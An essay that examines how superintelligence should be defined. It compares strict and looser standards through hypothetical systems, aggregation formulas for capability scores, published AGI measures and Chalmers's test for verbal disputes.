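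Companies have uneven abilities. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play. The article also says that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. No number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

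In a November 2025 talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures because they have capabilities that individuals lack. Kuipers (2012) had already described corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents, though he was mainly concerned with making them behave responsibly.

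Weyl's reason is practical, since he thinks engineers who picture superintelligence as a machine separate from people build worse AI. In his view, such AI is dangerous because it gets too little feedback from people, and not very useful because it doesn't fit into how they work. He prefers Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own part of it.

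Weyl's standard allows almost any deficit, since it counts religions as superintelligences and a religion cannot do long division. It also admits too much, because a pub quiz team would qualify by knowing more than any of its members, and hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence. His advice to engineers may still be good, because none of it depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. System J is a hard case for him because it has abilities that no person has but is bad at noticing its own errors, and he considers it more important for a system to monitor its own functioning than to complete tasks in a human-like way.

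### Schneider's hyperintelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) begins with a modest sense of general intelligence. Dogs and octopuses have it, unlike Deep Blue, because they combine information across senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. She then distinguishes several kinds of advanced AI by comparing their abilities with a normal human's.

| Schneider's term | What it requires | Deep Blue | System J |
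|---|---|---|---|
| Strict AGI | the same cognitive behavior as a normal human | no | no |
| Savant system | general intelligence with extreme strengths and significant deficits | no | yes |
| Superintelligence | outsmarting humans in every way, including social skills | no | no |
| Hyperintelligence | being either a savant system or a superintelligence | no | yes |

The table assumes that System J can connect what it knows about different subjects. Sotos counts calculators as savants, whereas Schneider uses the term for systems that are already general but have serious weaknesses.

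Schneider thinks AI could become superintelligent without ever being at human level. Many writers instead expect it to reach human level first and then improve itself until it is superintelligent. Suppose System J's designers keep training it until it judges people better than any diplomat and catches its own errors better than any auditor. If it has no other weaknesses, it is now superintelligent. But it was never a strict AGI, because its mathematics was already far beyond any human's while its judgement of people was still poor. The designers could have made it human-like only by making its mathematics worse, and Schneider doubts that anyone would do that just to satisfy a definition.

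This argument works because strict AGI has to match humans. If AGI meant *at least* human level in every domain, System J would become an AGI on the way to superintelligence, when its weakest domain reached human level.

Schneider wants the wider category because she worries that people who wait for strict AGI will overlook powerful systems that never resemble humans. She also needs it for her argument that AI systems, the internet and its users will form a "global brain". Her first premise is only that hyperintelligent AI will arrive, which can be true while savant systems still have their deficits. One drawback of the name is that "hyper" sounds stronger than "super", even though the category includes every superintelligence and many systems that fall short of it. People who meet the word without its definition will probably overestimate the systems it describes.

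She also suggests that some deficits may be permanent. AI might never reason well about consciousness, emotions or morality, in which case it would never be superintelligent in her sense, however far it surpassed people at everything else. She does not argue for this possibility at length. Unlike Pearce, she is concerned here with how well a system reasons about experience, which would affect its performance. If AI never reasons well about morality, nobody will build the superhuman moral adviser that Erler and Müller discuss.

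### Superiority in what matters

Another way to relax the standard is to ignore weaknesses that make no practical difference. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI researchers aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. The paper offers this goal as a replacement for AGI, not as a definition of superintelligence. If it were used as a standard for superintelligence, a system could qualify while being permanently bad at unimportant tasks and bad at important ones it hadn't yet learned.

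Their reason is that resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy *E* equally among *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So no system can be good at every computable task, and Goldfeder and colleagues infer that AI should specialize. The argument doesn't rule out the strict standard, though, because the list of domains that people care about is finite. With 20 domains, each gets *E*/20, and if *E* is large enough, that could be more than any human expert has available.

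Yudkowsky and Soares's strict definition has a similar restriction. It can excuse a few trivial weaknesses or many serious ones, depending on who lists the exceptions.

One common answer is to judge a domain's importance by its market value. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who thought that truly human-level systems should be able to do the tasks for which humans get paid, and OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". Evaluators can at least measure pay. But people don't get paid for voting or for sitting with a dying parent, and few would call those unimportant. Also, if a machine does a job very cheaply, the pay for that job will probably fall, so a domain could stop counting as important *because* the machine had mastered it.

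Employers would disagree about System J, since a drug company could overlook its poor judgement of people, but a bank has to judge people well to decide whom to trust with a loan.

A less subjective test is whether a weakness would allow others to defeat or exploit the system. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that nobody can compete with a superintelligence is close to this test. System J fails it, because anyone willing to flatter the system could influence its work. But even this test's result depends on the system's circumstances. Sotos imagines a human and a savant machine working as one system, which does at least as well as a human in every domain and far better in a few. If a shrewd colleague screened all of System J's visitors, its poor judgement of people would matter much less. System J would still be vulnerable whenever the colleague was away, so it seems more accurate to credit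 the pair with the missing ability than to say that System J has no important deficit.

### Do human blind spots excuse a machine's?

Defenders of a looser standard can appeal to the human weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel list. Goldfeder and colleagues go much further, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are fairly easy to write beat him. In their view, people seem to have general intelligence only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

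Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Musk and Hassabis are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

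Neither answer helps System J much. "Superintelligence" implies a comparison with humans, so a machine can pull ahead at tasks where humans fail. Carlsen's losses to computers show that machines can surpass people at chess, but they don't excuse a machine that is worse than the average shopkeeper at spotting a liar.

Another reply is that human blind spots are shared and expected. Schneider mentions confirmation bias, common mistakes in statistical reasoning, and a working memory that holds only about three to seven items. She says the biases of language models have different causes, such as malicious training data or prompts designed to mislead them. Since nearly everyone has the human limits, people have learned to work around them, for example by writing things down and asking someone else to check the accounts. Few workplaces have procedures for a colleague who is brilliant at biology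 but easily swayed by flattery.

But this reply shows only that the weaknesses are unfamiliar. After a few years of working with System J, people would expect it to trust flatterers, but it would be no better at judging character. Shared blind spots can be worse than unusual ones, because there may be nobody to notice a mistake that everyone makes, whereas most adults could catch System J's. Unfamiliar weaknesses are a good reason to be careful about relying on System J, but a better reason to deny that it is a superintelligence is that it does worse than ordinary people at something important.

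## How much weakness can an overall score hide?

One looser definition of superintelligence counts any system whose overall score is far above a human's, whatever it does badly. The score comes from an aggregation rule, a formula that turns a capability profile (the list of a system's performance levels) into one number. The most familiar rule is an average. Aggregation rules differ enormously in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses, but all the sensible ones agree on one kind of comparison.

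### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is ahead in every domain. Suppose human level is 1 in each of five domains, and System A scores 3 in all of them. Any overall score that rises with each ability must then rank System A above a human, because raising the human scores to 3 one at a time increases the overall score at each step. This holds whichever domains people think matter most.

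System B scores 10 in four of the domains but only 0.2 in the fifth, so it resembles System J. It doesn't dominate a human, and someone who cares almost exclusively about the fifth domain can rank it below one. Suppose a system leads by *g* in each of its strong domains and trails by *d* in its weak one. A weighted average puts it behind once the weak domain carries more than *g*/(*g* + *d*) of the weight. For System B against a human, *g* is 9 and *d* is 0.8, so the weak domain needs more than about 92% of the weight, or about eleven times as much as the other four put together.

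System B would therefore beat a human on nearly any weighted average that people would take seriously. This is partly because scores can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so System B can trail a human by at most 1 point but can lead by any amount. If its scores in its four strong domains rose from 10 to 100, the weak domain would need more than 99% of the weight for System B's average to fall below the human's.

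### Four ways to combine the same scores

The choice of formula makes a bigger difference than the choice of weights. Here the five domains count equally:

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add the scores and divide by five | 3 | 8.04 |
| Geometric mean | multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 3 | 4.57 |
| Harmonic mean | divide five by the sum of 1/score | 3 | 0.93 |
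| Minimum | take the lowest score | 3 | 0.2 |

System B is well ahead of System A on the arithmetic and geometric means, but below an ordinary human on the harmonic mean and the minimum. Strengths can offset a weakness fairly easily in the geometric mean. A system that scores 0.2 in one domain reaches human level overall if it is about one and a half times as good as a human in the other four. Strengths help much less in the harmonic mean. The weak domain alone adds 1/0.2, or 5, to the sum of reciprocals, so System B can never score above 1, even with infinite strength everywhere else. The minimum is the score in the weakest domain, so strengths in other domains don't raise it.

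The right rule depends on how the abilities combine in practice. Suppose the scores are speeds, measured in tasks per hour, and a human completes one task per hour in each domain. If System B spends an hour on each kind of task and the results add up, it completes 40.2 tasks while a human completes 5. The arithmetic mean describes this case well. If a project instead needs one task of each kind, System B does the four it is good at in 24 minutes but takes five hours on the last. A human would finish the project 24 minutes sooner than System B, and System A would finish it in an hour and 40 minutes. The harmonic mean is the right rule for this project. The minimum suits cases in which an opponent can choose where to attack.

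All these means require scores on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which 10 stands for ten times as much as 1. Speeds meet this condition, but it's hard to say what it would mean to judge character ten times as well as a human. Without such a scale, the result can depend on how evaluators record performance. If they measured hours per task instead of tasks per hour, System B's arithmetic mean would be 1.08 hours against a human's 1, so the same performance would make it 8% worse than a human instead of eight times better. This change doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on who is ahead in each domain.

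### Splitting and merging domains

As with System J's exceptions, counting domains differently can change System B's results without any change in its abilities. Suppose someone divides its weak domain into 20 parts, and it scores 0.2 in each. It then leads in four domains out of 24 instead of four out of five, and its arithmetic mean drops from 8.04 to 1.83, below System A's. If someone instead divides one of its strong domains into 20 parts, it leads in 23 out of 24, or 96%, which many people would call "virtually all".

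An evaluator can keep the mean at 8.04 by giving each of the 20 parts a twentieth of the original domain's weight. But this only preserves the original weights, which someone also had to choose.

Dividing a domain is less likely to overturn a claim of dominance, but it still can. If System A leads in every part of the domain, it still leads after the division. But an evaluator who has tested only the domain as a whole may then find a part in which System A does badly, as with Stockfish and locked positions. The evidence for dominance therefore extends only to the finest division anyone has tested.

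### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence seems to avoid the problem of choosing domains by including every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Legg and Hutter write it as:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, which chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
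- *E* is the set of all computable environments, and *μ* is one of them. The goal comes with the environment, in the form of rewards.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, so simple environments get more weight.
- *Υ* (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

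This score is a weighted sum, so it behaves like the arithmetic mean. Complete failure in one environment lowers an agent's score by at most that environment's weight. If the environment's shortest description is 20 bits long, the agent loses at most about a millionth of a point, and at 100 bits the loss is too small to notice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the score because environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine it, though almost all environments are more complex.

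System J's poor judgement of people would therefore hardly affect its score, since any environment with a flatterer in it presumably takes a very long program to describe. Its work in biology would make little difference either, for the same reason. The measure was not meant to reflect what matters to people, and Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a human would do on it. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below humans, because so much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses. It is therefore hard to say what score would count as far above human.

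The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest programs by a limited number of bits, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an extreme case involving AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter use to define the highest possible score. With a "dogmatic" prior, meaning starting assumptions that keep the agent from ever testing them, AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score.

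Such cases may be rare among natural choices of machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), researchers turned the formula into a practical test by randomly sampling programs from one simple reference machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine did not qualitatively change the results. They call this a single data point and still describe the dependence on the machine as perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem.

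No agent can escape this problem by outperforming all its rivals in every environment. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. But the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no at that point and survive. For any agent, somebody can devise an environment that punishes exactly what that agent would do. A strict standard therefore has to cover fewer environments, and Genewein and colleagues limit theirs to domains of human interest and activity.

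Giving every problem the same weight doesn't help. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes François Chollet on the theorem, but suggests that AI may already be smarter than any human on average across all problems, because a single system could combine many algorithms and pick the best one for each task. Yampolskiy thinks such a system would escape the theorem, but this is doubtful, since a program that picks between algorithms is itself an algorithm. His suggestion is more plausible for real-world problems, but then the ranking depends on which problems people include and how much each one counts.

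### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a much shorter list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which also underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 represents AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both.

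| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is an arithmetic mean, but strengths can offset weaknesses less than they do for System B, because each ability is capped at 10 points. A model better than every living mathematician would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5, and a model with a zero in any ability cannot score above 90. Only a system with full marks in all ten abilities reaches 100, so using the mean to decide whether a system is AGI is as strict as using its lowest score. The choice of rule does matter for measuring how close a system has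 come.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They compare the mind to an engine, in which a defective part limits the horsepower however good the other parts are. If this comparison is right, adding up scores for separate abilities is an odd way to estimate what the whole system can do.

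But the engine comparison may go too far the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people get around a model's lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text, such as all the code for a program, in its working memory, and how search tools make up for its unreliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them brittle and expensive. Relying on working memory, for instance, fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Still, the workarounds do succeed on shorter tasks, which suggests that strengths can compensate for some weaknesses, though this gets harder as the task gets longer. Neither the arithmetic mean nor the minimum describes this pattern very well.

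Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to cover the range in between. Fourati starts with a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how much strengths can compensate:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores for the separate abilities. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati's "coherence" score averages *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if *M*<sub>*p*</sub> stays high even as lower values of *p* give more weight to its weakest abilities.

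GPT-5's total drops sharply under averages that penalize low scores more heavily. Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58, a point above the figure in the table, and gets 50 when *p* is 0.5, 16 for the geometric mean and roughly zero for the harmonic mean. GPT-5's coherence score is 24, and GPT-4's is 7, compared with an arithmetic mean of 27. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. This adds three points to the arithmetic mean, but on the published scores it would raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

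Fourati sees support for the lower figures in two difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each on a different test. There is also no particular reason why a percentage on a set of puzzles should match a percentage on a battery of ten abilities, since harder puzzles would have produced a lower percentage.

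The results are also very sensitive to zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. In general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, but zero for culture. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 80 and the geometric mean is 6.3. If GPT-4 had scored 1% for culture, the geometric mean would have been about 40. That is a sixfold increase for a very small gain in knowledge, and test results are rarely accurate to within 1% anyway.

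The counting problem returns here as well. Fourati applies the stricter means *within* each ability, and GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning becomes 19% or 5%, depending on how the parts count. The cause is a zero for adapting to unstated rules, which the original 70% had absorbed. Fourati takes this as a sign that even 24 is too generous. It could equally be a sign that a strict average can get as low as one likes if evaluators keep dividing abilities until they find something that the system cannot do at all. (The same would happen to people.)

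Even Fourati's measure doesn't rule out serious deficits once scores have no upper limit. System B gets about 4.5 on it, compared with 3 for System A and 1 for a human. Fourati designed the measure for scores that stop at 100%, so this criticism doesn't apply to its original use. But a scale for superintelligence has to continue above human level, and the measure then allows a large enough strength to outweigh a weakness. Anyone who wants to exclude System B has to add a minimum score for each domain. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

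### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for the right formula is a mistake. They ask readers to imagine that someone has sorted all cognitive tasks into types, given each type a weight, and chosen a formula that penalizes severe incompetence. A system might then have an intelligence of "3.56 by the parameters of Model X". But there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. System B, for example, is eight times human level on one ordinary kind of average and slightly below human level on another.

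They don't think more research would identify the correct model, because they doubt that general intelligence is a single measurable thing. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success in achieving goals, but there are many kinds of goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weigh them. For example, seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do. It also isn't obvious how to weigh accumulated knowledge against the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

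A single number can still be useful if abilities rise and fall together. In humans they do to some extent. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is a fact about one species. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but nobody concludes that they have all the other abilities that an IQ score suggests in a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that when the correlations are weak, a single scale loses a huge amount of information.

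However, *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 papers that found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. So a single number might be a reasonable way to rank AI models against each other. It would be less useful for ranking them against humans, whose strengths follow a different pattern.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people should stop classifying AI as narrow AI, AGI or superintelligence. They consider Schneider's hyperintelligence much more likely than a system that outperforms humans in virtually every intellectual task, because they expect humans to keep some advantages as long as human minds work differently from machines.

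The argument is strong against definitions that rely on an overall score, but much weaker against those that rely on dominance. If Model Y uses the same five domains and gives higher scores for better performance, it cannot rank System A below a human. Someone who rejects any single scale of intelligence can therefore still say that System A is superior.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that the five domains are arbitrary, and that any list will favour what humans happen to value. They point out that a dolphin could just as unfairly fault people for their poor skills in the sea. This is a good objection to a general definition of intelligence, but the strict standard is explicitly about surpassing humans, so it makes sense to list things that humans do and care about. The objection has more force against the phrase "virtually all", because deciding which exceptions are small enough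 to ignore requires the kind of weighing they consider arbitrary.

Even if their prediction is right and no AI ever outperforms humans across the board, a strict standard would still be coherent, just as "immortal" is a meaningful word although everyone dies.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, but they see no reason to give up the idea of superintelligence. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* (If Anyone Builds It), they reply to critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They accept that intelligence is complicated and that more of it doesn't always bring more power. But they say that there is a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open up between AI and humans.

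The comparison shows that people can recognise a huge difference without a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they call chess programs and self-driving cars narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". If nearly every plausible measure gives the same result, it hardly matters that none is the correct one.

But humans probably don't dominate chimpanzees. Yampolskiy observes that humans are not a superset of all animal intelligences, because some animals can do things humans cannot. People cannot learn to speak animal "languages", for example. A chimpanzee very likely understands the calls and gestures of its own group better than any visiting scientist, and it may be better at remembering where the ripe fruit is. If those skills count as domains, some weighting of domains would rank the chimpanzee above humans. That weighting would be silly for most purposes,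 because it would have to ignore language, mathematics, engineering and almost everything else humans do with their minds.

The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe doesn't depend on being ahead in every domain. This fits their definition of superintelligence, which ignores unimportant exceptions, but it also gives some support to a looser standard. If humans can be vastly superior to chimpanzees without beating them at everything, an AI could presumably be vastly superior to humans in the same way. Such an AI would not meet the definitions from I. J. Good and Arbital, which allow no exceptions.

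The comparison with chimpanzees supports the cases for System J and System B less strongly. Humans have few weaknesses relative to chimpanzees, and can usually work around them by filming the animals or fitting them with tracking collars. Chimpanzees gain almost nothing from understanding their own calls better than humans do. System J is weak at judging people, and people could use that to mislead it about things that matter to both. The case for System B depends on what its fifth domain is. If the domain were sight-reading music, System B would be about as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees for most practical purposes. If the domain were learning from experience, System B's average of 8.04 would be a very poor guide to how it would fare against humans.

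## Is the disagreement only about words?

Two people can accept every number in a system's capability profile and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence. According to the linguistic view, they have nothing left to find out about the system. They are like two people who agree that a hill is 310 metres high but disagree about whether it is a mountain. Their answers show which standard each of them uses, but add no fact about the hill.

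On the linguistic view, someone who knows all of a system's strengths and deficits can't be wrong about the system just by choosing the wrong label. One standard can still be better than another, since it may be older or easier to apply.

### Turing's replacement

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) took a similar approach to the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", the question should be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced it with a question about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to identify the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

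Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he expected usage to change so much by the end of the twentieth century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He also conceded that he could not abandon the question altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute for it was fair. People now call newer terms meaningless too, as the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor has done with AGI, Ball reports in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*

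The same problem is worse for superintelligence, because there are several possible substitutes and System J satisfies some but not others. It outperforms the best living scientists, but an ordinary adult can deceive it.

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, but he still had to decide, when designing it, which domains to test and so which deficits count. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, so he sensibly restricted the players to typed messages.

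### Chalmers's test

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a method for detecting disputes that are only about words. His first example, from William James, is a dispute about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, so once they distinguish the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

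Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To test for this, they can follow three steps:

1. Ban the word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree that the sentence was true, they would agree on one answer to the original question, and if they came to agree that it was false, they would agree on the opposite answer.
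3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If there isn't, it is verbal.

One way to test whether a disagreement is only about words is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he held the knife. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have little left to dispute without the word "planet", because they agree about Pluto's size and orbit. The test can fail when a language has too few words to state the remaining disagreement, but English has plenty of ways to describe what a machine can do.

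Suppose Ada says System J is not a superintelligence and Ben says it is, though they agree about its strengths and deficits. They stop using the word "superintelligence" and its abbreviations, and look for something they still disagree about.

Ada and Ben may disagree about whether System J could design a better successor without human help. That is a factual question an experiment could settle, but it isn't part of their original dispute. Even if Ada became convinced that System J could do it, she would still refuse to call it superintelligent, because it would still trust flatterers. Ben requires only that System J be far ahead of every living mathematician and biologist, which it would be even if he became convinced that it couldn't design a better successor.

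They may also disagree about whether judging people is part of intelligence. But "intelligence" is as contested as the word they have just banned, so Chalmers would have them ban it as well and try again. If Ben applies "superintelligence" to anything with several vast strengths, no disagreement remains, and the dispute was verbal. But suppose he and Ada both require superiority in everything that matters, and he thinks that judging people and noticing one's own errors hardly matter in a machine built for science. If either persuaded the other on that point, they would agree about the label, so this version of the dispute is partly about values. As Chalmers points out, the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another.

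When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two terms, one for each meaning. "Superintelligence<sub>1</sub>" could mean a system that clearly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, and "superintelligence<sub>2</sub>" a system that far exceeds the best humans in several important domains, however bad it is at the rest. Ada and Ben can then immediately agree that System J is a superintelligence<sub>2</sub> and not a superintelligence<sub>1</sub>.

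Ada might still want to know whether it is *really* a superintelligence. Chalmers finds it hard to see what she could be asking. She could use a survey to find out what most speakers mean by the word, but to find out which meaning is more useful, she has to say what for. After that, he thinks, nothing important remains for anyone who isn't studying language. According to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the usual consequence of diagnosing a dispute as verbal is that people should declare it over.

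The marked words also help in checking arguments. "No human negotiator could outwit it" follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence<sub>1</sub>, but it is false of System J, a superintelligence<sub>2</sub>. With only one word for both, it is easy to establish a claim about one and apply it to the other without noticing the switch.

### Does Dario Amodei believe in superintelligence?

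A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows how verbal and factual disagreements get mixed up. The post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that many people misunderstand Anthropic because they think its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes in superintelligence. In the post, believing in superintelligence roughly means believing that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power to steer the world, and that building systems with such intelligence is practical.

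Several commenters objected. One thought that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" Amodei has predicted was clearly a superintelligence, and that Amodei just doesn't expect it to solve everything as quickly as others do. Another checked Bostrom's book and several dictionaries, and found that none of them made a huge impact part of the definition of superintelligence. The disagreement could then be described as Amodei expecting superintelligence to have less impact than the author does.

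The author replied that the post uses "superintelligence" sloppily, for a bundle of concepts and beliefs. One of those beliefs is that a vastly superhuman mind could develop advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades. The author offered to use a better name if anyone had one. The author also conceded that the post's definition didn't clearly exclude the country of geniuses, but declined to define the term further that night.

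Much of this argument disappears if everyone stops using the word "superintelligence". The author and these two critics agree that Amodei expects very large numbers of machines at the level of human geniuses, and that he expects slower change than the author does. They disagree about whether that counts as believing in superintelligence. The podcaster Liron Shapira applies the opposite label to Amodei, describing him as expecting a "superintelligence singularity" within a couple of years. Amodei's own essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses the term "powerful AI", which avoids the question.

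Some of the commenters' other questions are about what Amodei himself thinks. They ask, for example, whether he avoids the word because it would lose him political support, or whether he regards anything beyond his country of geniuses as somebody else's responsibility. These are factual questions, though outsiders can't easily answer them.

The most important remaining disagreement is between the author and Amodei, about how much a mind could achieve by being far more intelligent than any human. In an interview quoted by one commenter, Amodei says there are diminishing returns to intelligence. He thinks more intelligence keeps helping in chess and Go, but in biology people have to run experiments, and new medicines have to go through regulators. He doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than a hundred million geniuses.

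Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for thinking and seven for trials and approval. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years, making development only about 1.4 times as fast. But if it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half the trials, and regulators accepted this, the total would fall to three and a half years. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether greater intelligence can also shorten the work outside the computer.

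Amodei's critics in the comments think it can. One points out that human ability varies a lot even though every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, and infers that diminishing returns must set in far above the human level. This is decent evidence that minds can be much better than a typical human's, but weaker evidence of what they could do without experiments, since human geniuses have needed experiments too. The same commenter suggests that experiments mostly save computation, because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Another replies that the laws describe how things change but not what there is to begin with, so a reasoner would still have to find out what a dog is.

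Amodei also says in the interview that an AI that didn't care about humans could go off to Mars and build its own society, but that AI can improve human society humanely only up to a maximum rate. If that is his view, he and the author may disagree less about what a far more intelligent mind could do than about what anyone should let it do. Both questions can be asked without the word "superintelligence". The strict and looser standards don't settle them, because the strict standard specifies how able a system must be in each domain but not what it would achieve with those abilities.

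### Does the choice matter anyway?

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, but the answer can change how a whole community feels about the act. Contracts and laws also depend on what their words mean, so a court can't settle a dispute over "superintelligence" in a statute by removing the word. Chalmers therefore distinguishes verbal disputes from *merely* verbal ones, in which the choice of word doesn't matter.

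People who learned a word under one standard will keep drawing the conclusions that went with it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has built a superintelligence, meaning System J. A reader who learned the word from Bostrom will assume that the machine reads people at least as well as a diplomat does, and may decide that trying to trick it is pointless. A defender of the linguistic view can answer that the newspaper should state its standard, since the reporting caused the mistake and the machine is equally gullible whatever it is called.

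That works in a seminar but is harder to arrange for the public. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that Chalmers assumes people control what their words mean. It adds that he has no theory of topics, so he can't say when two people who use a word differently are still talking about the same thing. A journalist can define "superintelligence" in the fourth paragraph, but most readers will only see the headline. I think the linguistic view is wrong to treat the choice of word as unimportant, even if it is right about System J.

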